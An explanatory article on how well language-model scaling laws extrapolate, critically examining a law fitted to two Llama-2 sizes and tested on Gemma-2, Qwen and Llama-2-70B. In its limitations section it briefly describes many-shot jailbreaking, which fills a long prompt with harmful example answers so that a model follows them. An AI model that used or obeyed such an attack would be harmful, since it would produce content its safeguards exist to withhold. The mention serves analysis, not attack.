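# How well scaling laws fitted over a narrow range of compute predict much larger and much smaller models

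## What does it mean to extrapolate a scaling law?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the performance of a machine-learning model, usually a language model, from the amount of computation used to train it, or from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Researchers find these formulas by training a set of models at different scales and fitting a curve to the results. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) worked out such curves for language models, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gave them the form now widely used. To extrapolate a scaling law is to use the fitted curve to predict the performance of a model trained with more compute than any model used in the fit, or with less than any of them.

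Developers extrapolate scaling laws because they can try many settings on small models but can typically train their largest model only once. They use the small runs to choose that model's size and training data, a practice that Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, call "derisking expensive training runs". Mistakes can be expensive. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' study had 1.5 billion, and Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that GPT-3 and its contemporaries were much too large for the amount of text they had seen. Forecasters use the same curves to project AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, according to the forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, takes them as a sign that progress will stall fairly soon unless something new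 intervenes, such as models that speed up AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers algorithmic improvements that help little at small compute and a great deal at large compute, and guesses that they only slightly weaken the case for runaway progress in AI software. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a law can be extrapolated upwards and remain accurate.

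### Training compute

A language model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training it reads text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation. The usual estimate is

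C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about two, because the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the "backward pass") takes about twice as many, which adds another four.

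Take Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put it at 6.48 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Its training text ran to 2.0 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (6.48 × 10^9) × (2.0 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOPs.

Its larger sibling Llama-2-13B has 12.7 billion non-embedding parameters and saw the same number of tokens, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs.

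The estimate is rough but good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. That error is small when the models being compared differ by factors of ten. Li and colleagues note that it can be larger for models that process very long texts, because they need additional computation that increases with the length of the text.

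### Two formulas for the loss

Most scaling laws predict the loss, which is a model's average error in predicting each next token of a test text. The error on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 corresponds to assigning the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study and now at Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. Kaplan also points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, but a scaling law for loss does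 not describe the finished product.

The simpler of the two basic formulas needs only compute:

L(C) = E + k / C^γ

Here L is the predicted loss and C is the training compute. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. E is the irreducible loss, which the predicted loss approaches as compute grows without limit. E must be above zero because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their original curves without this term, though they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

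Without the floor, the scaling law is a pure power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated an exponent γ of about 0.05 for models that use their compute well. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whether the compute grows from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs or from 10^23 to 10^24. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −γ, because log L = log k − γ log C. With a floor E, only the part of the loss above it, L − E, follows a straight line, and the curve for the loss itself flattens as compute grows. If there is a floor, extending a straight line through the measured losses will therefore eventually give a forecast that is too low.

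Hoffmann and colleagues' formula keeps model size and data apart. People call it the Chinchilla form, after the model that they trained to test their conclusions:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if training were perfect. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

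Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Doubling the number of parameters would reduce the parameter penalty by about a fifth and leave the other terms unchanged. These values are best taken as an illustration. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula, but Li and colleagues report that the refit did not recover the published law.

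Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Loss is lowest at some split in between, and a model with that split is compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues put this split in a different place than Kaplan and colleagues did. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−0.15) for compute-optimal models. The Chinchilla form then reduces to the compute-only formula, and ten times the compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to the floor. This is consistent with the 0.05 above, which describes the whole loss without subtracting the floor.

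The compute-only formula assumes the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens. As *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains, researchers fit it to the lowest loss at each level of compute, while the Chinchilla form also covers other splits. A common rule of thumb for the best split is 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more tokens, because small models take less compute to run afterwards. Llama-2-7B, for example, saw about 310 tokens per parameter. Such over-trained models have a somewhat higher loss than compute-optimal models trained with the same compute, so a curve fitted to compute-optimal models will predict too low a loss for them.

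Benchmark scores, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, need a different kind of curve because they can't exceed 100%.

### Fitting the curve and reading the errors

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) describes how to fit the Chinchilla form. Researchers train a series of models with one architecture and record N, D and the loss for each. They then choose trial values for the five constants, use the formula to predict each model's loss, and compare the logarithms of the predicted and real losses. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the constants to make the average penalty for these differences as small as it can.

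The choice of penalty affects extrapolation. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses ordinary least squares, which squares each difference, so a single odd run can shift the whole curve. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had more than 400 models, instead used the Huber loss, which squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. When they raised the threshold between small and large differences, the curve followed the low-compute runs too closely and predicted larger, held-out runs poorly.

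The fitting range is the span of compute between the smallest and largest training runs used in the fit. In one of their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used nine levels of compute from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, a factor of 500. Montgomery and colleagues fitted their scaling law to versions of the two Llama-2 models above, which range from 7.8 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, a factor of two. The natural measure of an extrapolation is the ratio between the new model's compute and the nearer end of the range. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to find the best model size for 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the compute used to train DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which is about 190 times the highest of their nine levels.

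A residual is the observed benchmark score or loss minus the predicted one. A law under-predicts a model when the model performs better than forecast, and over-predicts it when the model performs worse. Because a higher score is better but a higher loss is worse, under-prediction gives a positive residual for scores and a negative residual for loss. For example, a law under-predicts a model if it predicts an accuracy of 0.60 and the model reaches 0.65 (a residual of +0.05), or if it predicts a loss of 2.00 and the model reaches 1.95 (a residual of −0.05).

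A curve can leave residuals even when nothing is wrong with it. Choshen and colleagues cite differences in loss of up to 3.5% between models that share an architecture and differ only in their random starting point. No formula in N and D can predict these differences.

### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Statisticians call a case out of distribution when it is unlike the data used for the fit. In work on scaling laws, the phrase refers to three different situations.

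In the proper sense, extrapolating a scaling law means applying it to a model whose compute lies outside the fitting range while everything else stays the same. Li and Maddison, for example, fitted the Chinchilla form to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and tested it on higher-compute runs, the largest of which used 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. All the models came from one series, so this tests only whether the curve keeps its shape outside the fitting range.

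Extrapolating a scaling law can also mean applying it to a model from a different family, or to one trained with a different architecture, data or optimiser settings. Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and found that all five constants of the Chinchilla form often differ dramatically between families. A model can therefore be in the middle of the fitting range and still fall off the fitted curve because its family follows a different one.

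The evaluation may also use different text or tasks from those used to fit the law. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and other collections. The loss on these collections was higher than the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount as both fell. For loss, at least, this looks like the mildest of the three changes, since measuring the gap once is enough to correct for most of it.

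Several of these changes often happen at once. If we fit a law to Llama-2 models and apply it to Google's Gemma-2-27B, both the compute and the recipe are new, and we cannot separate their effects using the residual alone.

### Same recipe, or someone else's model

Researchers test extrapolations in two ways. The first is to keep the training recipe fixed and change the scale, as Gadre and colleagues did when they predicted the loss of larger runs from experiments with 300 times less compute. The recipe must include rules for setting the batch size (how much text the model processes per adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), because their best values change with scale. This kind of test isolates the effect of compute, and it is relevant to developers who want to predict how their own next model will perform.

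A backtest avoids the expense of a large training run by using models that already exist. Choshen and colleagues set aside the largest models in each family, fitted a law to the rest, and compared its forecasts with the largest models' observed losses. They report the size of the error as a share of the observed loss, which makes families easy to compare but doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low.

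The other way is to apply a law fitted to one developer's models to models from other developers. This takes few resources because the models are public and their parameter and token counts usually are too. It is also closer to the forecaster's problem, which is how much can be inferred about a model from its compute alone when little else about it is public. However, the residual then includes differences in training recipe as well as any failure of the curve. Loss is also hard to compare across developers because they split text into tokens differently, and Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their laws depend on how this is done. Benchmark scores are easier to compare. Montgomery and colleagues used them to test their Llama-2 fit on five other models, four from Alibaba and Google and only one, Llama-2-70B, from the family used for the fit.

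## What happened when a law fitted to two Llama-2 sizes was tried on five other models?

Montgomery and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark scores from both a model's training compute and the length of its prompt. Prompt length matters because a prompt can include demonstrations (solved examples that come before the question), and models tend to answer better after seeing a few. It also matters because every model has a context limit, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, and its answers break down when the prompt is longer than that. Most of the study is about prompts, and the test on five other models takes up one short subsection. But that test applies a law fitted over a very narrow range of compute to models with as little as a third of the compute and as much as 13 times more.

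### The formula

The predicted score is a product of three terms:

P = [1 − exp(−A × (C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B × (n/n₀)^β)] × σ(n − n_max)

P is the score, from 0 to 1. C is the training compute, n is the length of the prompt in tokens, and n_max is the context limit. The constants A, C₀, α, B, n₀ and β take different values for each task.

The first bracket describes the effect of compute. When C is small, the bracket nearly equals A × (C/C₀)^α, so the score rises as a power law. As C grows, the bracket levels off at 1, which keeps the predicted score from exceeding 100%. On common sense questions the fitted exponent α is 0.40, so ten times the compute multiplies A × (C/C₀)^α by about 2.5. That quantity is about 0.76 for Llama-2-7B and 1.0 for Llama-2-13B, so the bracket is about 0.53 for the 7B model and 0.63 for the 13B model.

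The second bracket has the same form as the first, with prompt length in place of compute. Montgomery and colleagues multiply the two brackets because they expect a shortage of either compute or prompt length to limit the benefit of the other. Extra demonstrations, for example, would help only if the model were good enough to learn from them.

The last term, σ, is a penalty that drops sharply from 1 to 0 when the prompt passes the context limit. The usual sigmoid rises instead, so the term as printed needs its sign reversed. Without the penalty, the average error on arithmetic in the fitted data rises from 0.010 to 0.029.

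The arithmetic scores of the original Llama-2-7B illustrate the last two terms. Its accuracy is 0.089 with no demonstrations and 0.136 with 15. With 127 demonstrations, the prompts exceed the model's 4,096-token limit, and accuracy falls to 0.014.

A and C₀ affect the formula's prediction only through A/C₀^α, so a larger A can always offset a larger C₀. The data can therefore determine only two numbers for compute, A/C₀^α and the exponent α, and likewise two for prompt length.

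### Twelve checkpoints at two levels of compute

To study long prompts, Montgomery and colleagues used versions of Llama-2 whose context limits had been raised with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents positions in a text and then briefly trains the model on longer texts. They made the 8k, 16k and 32k-token versions of both sizes themselves (k stands for 1,024) by training on a collection of books, and took the 64k and 128k versions from YaRN's developers. With Meta's two originals, they had 12 checkpoints, or saved models, six of each size.

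They tested the checkpoints on three tasks:

- **Arithmetic reasoning:** 3,550 mathematics problems from four collections. One of these, DeepMind Mathematics, supplies 2,800 of them and so dominates the average.
- **Common sense reasoning:** 1,750 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and basic science.
- **Machine translation:** 1,250 passages to translate into English, 250 each from German, French, Hindi, Czech and Russian. The score is BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

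That makes 6,550 distinct questions. Each appears with ten different numbers of demonstrations, from none to 511, for a total of 65,500 test items.

Montgomery and colleagues averaged each checkpoint's scores at each number of demonstrations, which left 120 data points per task. To fit the constants for each task, they first searched within wide bounds using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the better candidates. They then refined the best candidate with a local optimiser. Using both stages reduces the risk of settling on constants that fit better than nearby values but worse than more distant ones.

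The resulting curves follow the data closely. The average absolute error is 0.010 on arithmetic, 0.037 on common sense and 0.007 on translation.

However, these errors are weak evidence that the compute term has the right shape. Extending the context limit added at most 3.4 billion training tokens to the original 2 trillion, which raises a model's compute by less than 0.2%. The 12 checkpoints therefore cover effectively two levels of compute, a factor of two apart, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through almost any two rising points. Many other curves would have fitted these levels equally well but made different predictions beyond them.

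Montgomery and colleagues had much richer data on prompt length, so they could fit the law to several lengths before extrapolating. When they refitted it without prompts longer than 10,000 tokens and used it to predict results on the longer ones, the average errors were 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006.

### The residuals

The five test models were Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B, three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, and Llama-2-70B. Montgomery and colleagues evaluated each at its context limit, which they took to be 32k tokens for Qwen and 4k for the others. Gemma-2 can handle 8k, but half of its layers look back over only the most recent 4,096 tokens (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024), and the testing software did not support this arrangement.

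In the table below, a positive residual is an under-prediction.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Distance from fitting range | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10^22 | 3.2 times below | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10^22 | 2.0 times below | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.6 times above | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
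| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10^23 | 5.4 times above | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 13 times above | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |
| *Mean absolute error, test models* | | | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.042 |
| *Mean absolute error, fitted data* | | | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.007 |

The Qwen model is the smallest of the five, but it was not trained with the least compute. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that the Qwen2.5 series was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Gemma-2-2B has several times as many parameters but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens. The law's only input is total compute, so its predictions don't depend on how that compute is split between parameters and tokens.

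Errors on the test models are larger than those on the fitted data, by a factor of about four for arithmetic, two and a half for common sense and six for translation. Gemma-2-2B accounts for much of the common sense error, which averages 0.090 with that model and 0.047 without it.

Montgomery and colleagues call this good generalisation and point out that many of the errors are near or below 5 percentage points. Of the 15 errors, 11 are indeed smaller than 0.06. But 5 points is a lot on arithmetic and translation. No Llama-2 checkpoint in the fit scored above 0.18 on arithmetic or much above that on translation. The fitted curves put the 7B and 13B models only about 0.02 apart on each task, so an error of 0.05 is more than twice the gap between them.

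The published constants can be used to estimate roughly what the law predicted for each test model. For Gemma-2-2B on arithmetic, the prediction was about 0.10, and the model scored 0.066 higher, or about two-thirds better than predicted. For the Qwen model on translation, the prediction was about 0.12, and the model scored only half that. The average error is about a third of the predicted score on arithmetic, slightly less on translation and under a fifth on common sense. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that the law generalises worst on common sense, which is true in percentage points, but relative to the predicted scores it does best there.

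We can compare the law with a simple baseline that ignores compute and guesses that every test model will score the same as Llama-2-13B. Based on scores reconstructed from the forecasts and residuals, that guess would be off by about 0.07 on arithmetic, 0.16 on common sense and 0.05 on translation. The law's error is around 40% smaller on arithmetic and common sense, but barely smaller on translation.

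### How far the test reached

According to the paper's abstract, the law generalises across "three orders of magnitude in training compute", but the largest test model in the table used only about 83 times the compute of the smallest, which is just under two orders of magnitude. The parameter and token counts in *Gemma 2* confirm the compute figures at both ends. The claim may come from the exponents, which run from 10^22 through 10^23 to 10^24, but values with three different exponents need not span a factor of a thousand.

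The factor of 83 compares the largest test model with the smallest. The fitting range lies between them, so each forecast extrapolated less far, by a factor of 13 at most.

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a survey and position paper, repeats the larger figure, describing the formula as fitting "in-distribution" performance across three orders of magnitude of compute. That figure is the overstated span of the tests, whereas the fit itself covered a factor of two.

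### Does the law predict too low at small compute and too high at large?

Montgomery and colleagues summarise the residuals by saying that the law tends to underestimate performance when compute is small and to overestimate it slightly when compute is large. (One possible cause is that the formula always runs from a floor of 0 to a ceiling of 1, whatever the real limits of the test.)

Five of the six residuals below the fitting range are positive, which suggests that the law under-predicts performance at small compute. But the six come from only two models, and a model that is unusually good for its compute will tend to beat the forecast on several tasks. For one of the two, the Qwen model, the law clearly under-predicted one result, clearly over-predicted another and was close on the third.

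The evidence at large compute is weaker. Only five of the nine residuals above the range are negative, about as many as expected by chance, and the nine average −0.006. The Gemma-2-9B results contradict the summary on all three tasks. On arithmetic, the average residual for the three larger models is +0.030.

The forecast errors on arithmetic seem to depend more on the developer than on compute. All four models from Alibaba and Google beat the forecast, whether their compute was below or above the fitting range, while Llama-2-70B matched it almost exactly. The simplest explanation is that the newer training recipes produced models that were better at arithmetic for the same compute.

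The best support for the summary comes from comparing the three Gemma-2 models. As compute grows, their residuals fall from +0.260 to +0.051 to −0.099 on common sense, and from +0.059 to +0.017 to −0.054 on translation. But Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, teaching them to match a larger model's output probabilities instead of only the next token, and trained the 27B model without it. If distillation improved the two smaller models, the residuals would fall like this even if the law predicted the effect of compute perfectly.

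### The effect of the recipe

Another test in the study gives an idea of how much the recipe can matter. Montgomery and colleagues also tested their law on a version of Llama-2-7B that Together had extended to 32k tokens by a different method. Its total compute is almost identical to that of the corresponding YaRN version. Apart from the extension method, the main difference was the additional training text. Together used 1.5 billion tokens of varied data, while the YaRN version used about 0.8 billion tokens of books.

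Both versions had small residuals on arithmetic and translation. On common sense, Together's version beat the forecast by 0.079, compared with 0.014 for the YaRN version. Montgomery and colleagues regard the errors as similar overall, but the 0.079 residual is larger than three of the five common sense residuals in the main test, and it occurred at a compute level the law was fitted to. If a small amount of extra training can move a score that far, we can't attribute a residual of 0.05 on another company's model to extrapolation in compute.

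Llama-2-70B, from the same family as the fitted models, largely avoids this problem. *Llama 2* (2023), which introduced the family, describes a new mix of training data that the models share. However, *Attention Satisfies* (2023) notes that the 70B model uses grouped-query attention instead of the standard multi-head design. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several parts of the attention mechanism share stored information. This difference probably has little effect on the scores. When Google's researchers compared the two designs in a 9B model, the average over four benchmarks differed by only half a point.

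The errors for Llama-2-70B are small, at −0.002 on arithmetic, −0.031 on common sense and −0.025 on translation. The arithmetic and common sense errors are smaller than the average error in the fitted data, even though the model used more than five times the compute of any model in the fit. On common sense, the law predicted a score of about 0.86, compared with about 0.63 for Llama-2-13B, and the 70B model reached about 0.83. On translation, it predicted a rise from about 0.16 to 0.22, but the model reached only about 0.20, so roughly a third of the predicted improvement did not occur. All three errors are negative, which is consistent with the claim that the law slightly over-predicts at large compute, but a single model is weak evidence for it.

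In this study, a model's distance from the fitting range poorly predicts the size of its error. Averaged over the three tasks, the absolute error is 0.019 for Llama-2-70B, 0.041 for the Qwen model, 0.046 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.059 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.128 for Gemma-2-2B. Llama-2-70B has the smallest error although it is the second most distant model, and Gemma-2-2B has the largest although it is only about a factor of three outside the range.

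### The limitations that the study acknowledges

Montgomery and colleagues warn that their curves, fitted over a narrow range of compute, may fail for models trained with far more. They add that the basic assumption, that performance improves with compute and context, may not hold at extreme scales or under many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers so that the model will follow them.

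They also acknowledge that the formula leaves out the mix of training data, the architecture and any later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. They think these factors probably change the best values of the constants but not the form of the equation. That would be a reasonable defence of the formula, but it weakens the test on other families. If Gemma-2 needs its own constants, there is no reason to expect those fitted to Llama-2 to predict its scores. A fairer test would refit the equation to several Gemma-2 models that share a training recipe and then predict the scores of a larger model trained with it.

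## Why can one fit err in opposite directions at small and large compute?

On common sense questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.260 above the forecast from the Llama-2 fit, and Gemma-2-27B scored 0.099 below it. A single wrong slope can cause both errors. Data from a narrow range of compute determine the height of a fitted line fairly well but its slope poorly, and a line with the wrong slope is too low on one side of the range and too high on the other.

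### Errors of slope and errors of curvature

On an imaginary benchmark, accuracy rises by 0.10 for every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher trains two models, one with twice the compute of the other, a difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude. On the true trend they would score 0.585 and 0.615, but by chance they score 0.579 and 0.621. Each score is off by only 0.006, but the line through them rises by 0.042 over 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 0.14 per tenfold increase instead of 0.10.

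The line is exactly right, at 0.60, midway between the two models. It is wrong in both directions away from that midpoint, as the left half of the table below shows.

In the right half, the two measurements contain no error, but the true trend flattens. Accuracy rises by 0.14 over the tenfold increase below the midpoint and by 0.06 over the tenfold increase above it. A straight line fits the two models almost perfectly but lies above the true trend on both sides of them.

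| Compute relative to midpoint | Slope too steep: observed | Predicted | Residual | Trend flattens: observed | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| Ten times | 0.70 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

Residuals of opposite sign at the two ends therefore point to a wrong slope, and residuals of the same sign point to wrong curvature. A fit can have both errors. If the two test models are equally far from the midpoint, half the difference between their residuals measures the slope error and half the sum measures the curvature error. For example, residuals of +0.01 at the small end and −0.07 at the large end would mean a slope error of 0.04 and a curvature error of 0.03.

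This diagnostic can mislead when the test models come from other families. A better training recipe may raise scores by a similar amount at every level of compute, which gives residuals of the same sign even if the curve has the right shape. Models close to the fitting range help distinguish a recipe effect from a curvature error, because only the curvature error is small there. On arithmetic, the Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B score clearly above the forecast even though their compute is within a factor of three of the range, which again suggests a recipe effect.

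Errors of opposite sign at small and large compute are not conclusive evidence that the fitted slope is wrong either. Accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. A fitted curve with too low a floor and too high a ceiling will under-predict the accuracy of small models and over-predict that of large ones, even if its slope in the middle is right.

With enough levels of compute, some of these faults show up before anyone extrapolates. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend checking the residuals for trends, which reveal a changing slope or floor, before using a fit to plan a larger run. This check doesn't work with only two levels of compute, because they are too few to show a trend in the residuals.

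### How much noise tilts the line

We can calculate exactly how noise affects a line through scores measured at two levels of compute. Let the levels be Δ apart in log₁₀ compute, and let each score have an independent random error with standard deviation σ.

The height of the line at the midpoint is the average of the two scores, so its variance is σ²/2. The slope is the difference between the scores divided by Δ, so its variance is 2σ²/Δ². The errors in the average and the difference are uncorrelated, which means that their contributions add. At a distance d from the midpoint, the slope's contribution is multiplied by d², and the result is

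standard error at distance d = σ × √(1/2 + 2d²/Δ²).

At either of the two fitted levels, d = Δ/2 and the formula gives σ. Far outside the range, the second term dominates, and the error grows nearly in proportion to d/Δ, the distance of the forecast relative to the width of the fitting range.

For the two Llama-2 sizes, Δ is 0.29 and the midpoint is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. The standard error is 3.3σ at Gemma-2-2B, 4.3σ at Llama-2-70B and 6.2σ at Gemma-2-27B. If the two compute levels used in the fit had differed by a factor of 100, with the same midpoint, the standard error at Gemma-2-27B would have been 1.1σ.

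*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for any number of scales. The forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and each weight (the "leverage") is how much the forecast changes per unit of error in that measurement. For two levels, the weight is 1/2 + d/Δ on the upper level and 1/2 − d/Δ on the lower, where d is negative below the midpoint.

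An error in one score can push a straight line's forecasts in opposite directions at large and small compute. The Llama-2-13B score has a weight of 4.8 in the forecast for Gemma-2-27B and −1.7 in the forecast for Gemma-2-2B. If that score were 0.01 too high, the line would forecast 0.048 too much for Gemma-2-27B and 0.017 too little for Gemma-2-2B.

Fitting more scales makes the forecast less fragile. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, a researcher fits four evenly spaced scales and forecasts one step beyond the largest. The forecast is a weighted sum of the four results, with weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from the smallest scale to the largest. An error in the largest run therefore carries over to the forecast in full, and an error in the second smallest has no effect.

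These results hold on a scale where the fitted curve is a straight line. For Montgomery and colleagues' compute term, that scale is ln(−ln(1 − P)), which rises in proportion to log C. Converting back to accuracy shrinks the errors where the curve is flat. On common sense, the multiples of σ fall to about 2.7 at Gemma-2-2B and 2.9 at Gemma-2-27B.

σ is harder to estimate. With 1,750 questions and an accuracy near one half, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 0.012, which would grow to roughly 0.03 in the predictions for both Gemma models. That is much smaller than the actual errors of 0.260 and 0.099. Even 0.03 may be too high, because both Llama-2 sizes answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both scores and mostly shift the line rather than tilt it.

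But σ should also include how much better or worse a training run turns out than expected for its compute. Averaging the six checkpoints of each size cannot remove this variation, because they all come from a single base model. If the variation raised σ to 0.03, the standard errors would be 0.08 to 0.09. The miss on Gemma-2-27B would then be unremarkable, but the miss on Gemma-2-2B would still be about three standard errors.

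### Rebuilding the common sense curve

The published constants for common sense are A = 99.39, C₀ = 1.5 × 10^28 and α = 0.40. If the prompt is long enough to be fully useful and still within the context limit, the other two terms are close to 1, which leaves

P = 1 − exp(−99.39 × (C / (1.5 × 10^28))^0.40).

For Gemma-2-2B, C/C₀ is 1.6 × 10^−6. Raising this to the power 0.40 gives 0.0048, multiplying by 99.39 gives 0.48, and 1 − exp(−0.48) is 0.38. The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The last column is each test model's implied actual score, which is the forecast plus the published residual.

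| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Rebuilt forecast | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10^22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.8 × 10^22 | 0.53 | (fitted) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.63 | (fitted) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10^23 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10^23 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

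These values are approximate because the constants are rounded. An exponent printed as 0.40 could be anything from 0.395 to 0.405, which together with the rounding of C₀ can move a forecast by up to about 0.03. The two fitted values are close to the real scores with seven demonstrations, which were 0.536 for the original Llama-2-7B and 0.660 for Llama-2-13B.

The sampling of questions alone would give the exponent a standard error of about 0.07. Lowering the exponent to 0.33, with the curve held fixed at its midpoint, raises the forecast for Gemma-2-2B from 0.38 to 0.41 and lowers the forecast for Gemma-2-27B from 0.94 to 0.90, moving both toward the measured values. An exponent of about 0.25, roughly two standard errors below the published one, would eliminate the error on Gemma-2-27B.

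A different slope cannot fully explain Gemma-2-2B's score, though. The model scored about as well as Llama-2-13B with a sixth of the compute. Any curve that rises with compute and passes through the two Llama-2 levels must be below 0.53 at Gemma-2-2B's compute, so at least 0.11 of the 0.26 residual must come from something other than the slope. The obvious candidate is the model's recipe, which included distillation. The Qwen result also suggests this, because that model is below the fitting range too and the curve predicted its score almost exactly.

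Only the combination of A and C₀ affects the curve, so A = 1 with C₀ = 1.5 × 10^23 would give the same common sense curve as the published pair. The fitting shows signs of this. Montgomery and colleagues allowed A to go up to 100 and C₀ up to 10^30, and the optimiser ended near one of these limits on two of the three tasks, with A = 99.39 on common sense and C₀ = 9.7 × 10^29 on arithmetic. This redundancy doesn't affect the forecasts, but the shape of the curve matters more, and it can't be tested with only two levels of compute.

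### Floors and ceilings

The formula's predicted scores range from 0 to 1, and neither limit is realistic for multiple-choice questions. The common sense questions offer between two and five options, so random guessing would get roughly a third of them right. Below about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, which is not far below Gemma-2-2B's compute, the formula predicts scores worse than guessing, and at 10^21 FLOPs it predicts only 0.13.

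Models in this study could score below chance. They had to write their answers in up to five tokens, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct choice, so a model that failed to name an option scored nothing. Llama-2's accuracy fell to zero once the prompts were well past the context limit. But a small model that has learned the answer format from the demonstrations should do about as well as guessing, even if it has learned nothing else, and the formula doesn't account for this.

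At the high end of the compute range, the implied scores barely rise. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B scored between 0.82 and 0.84, although compute rose fivefold across the three and the formula predicted a rise from 0.77 to 0.94. One explanation is that the test has a practical ceiling below 1, which can happen if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the model's loss is still improving.

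The evidence for a ceiling is weak. The three models were trained with different recipes. Llama-2-70B is from an older family, and Google distilled the 9B model but not the 27B. Rebuilding the translation curve in the same way gives the same three models scores of about 0.20 to 0.21, which are just as flat but probably far from the highest score a good translation could get. Differences in recipe may therefore hide a benefit from compute that would be visible within one family.

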